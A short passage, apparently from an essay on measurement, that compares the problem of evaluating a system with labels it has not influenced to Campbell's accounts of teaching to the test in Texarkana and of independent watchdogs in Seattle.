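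Measuring it again requires labels that the system has not influenced. Campbell faced the same problem with people. He noted that an outside evaluator had discovered that students in Texarkana were being taught the test answers, and that a teachers' union had acted as watchdog in a later study in Seattle. He recommended making such independent checks a permanent part of social programs.
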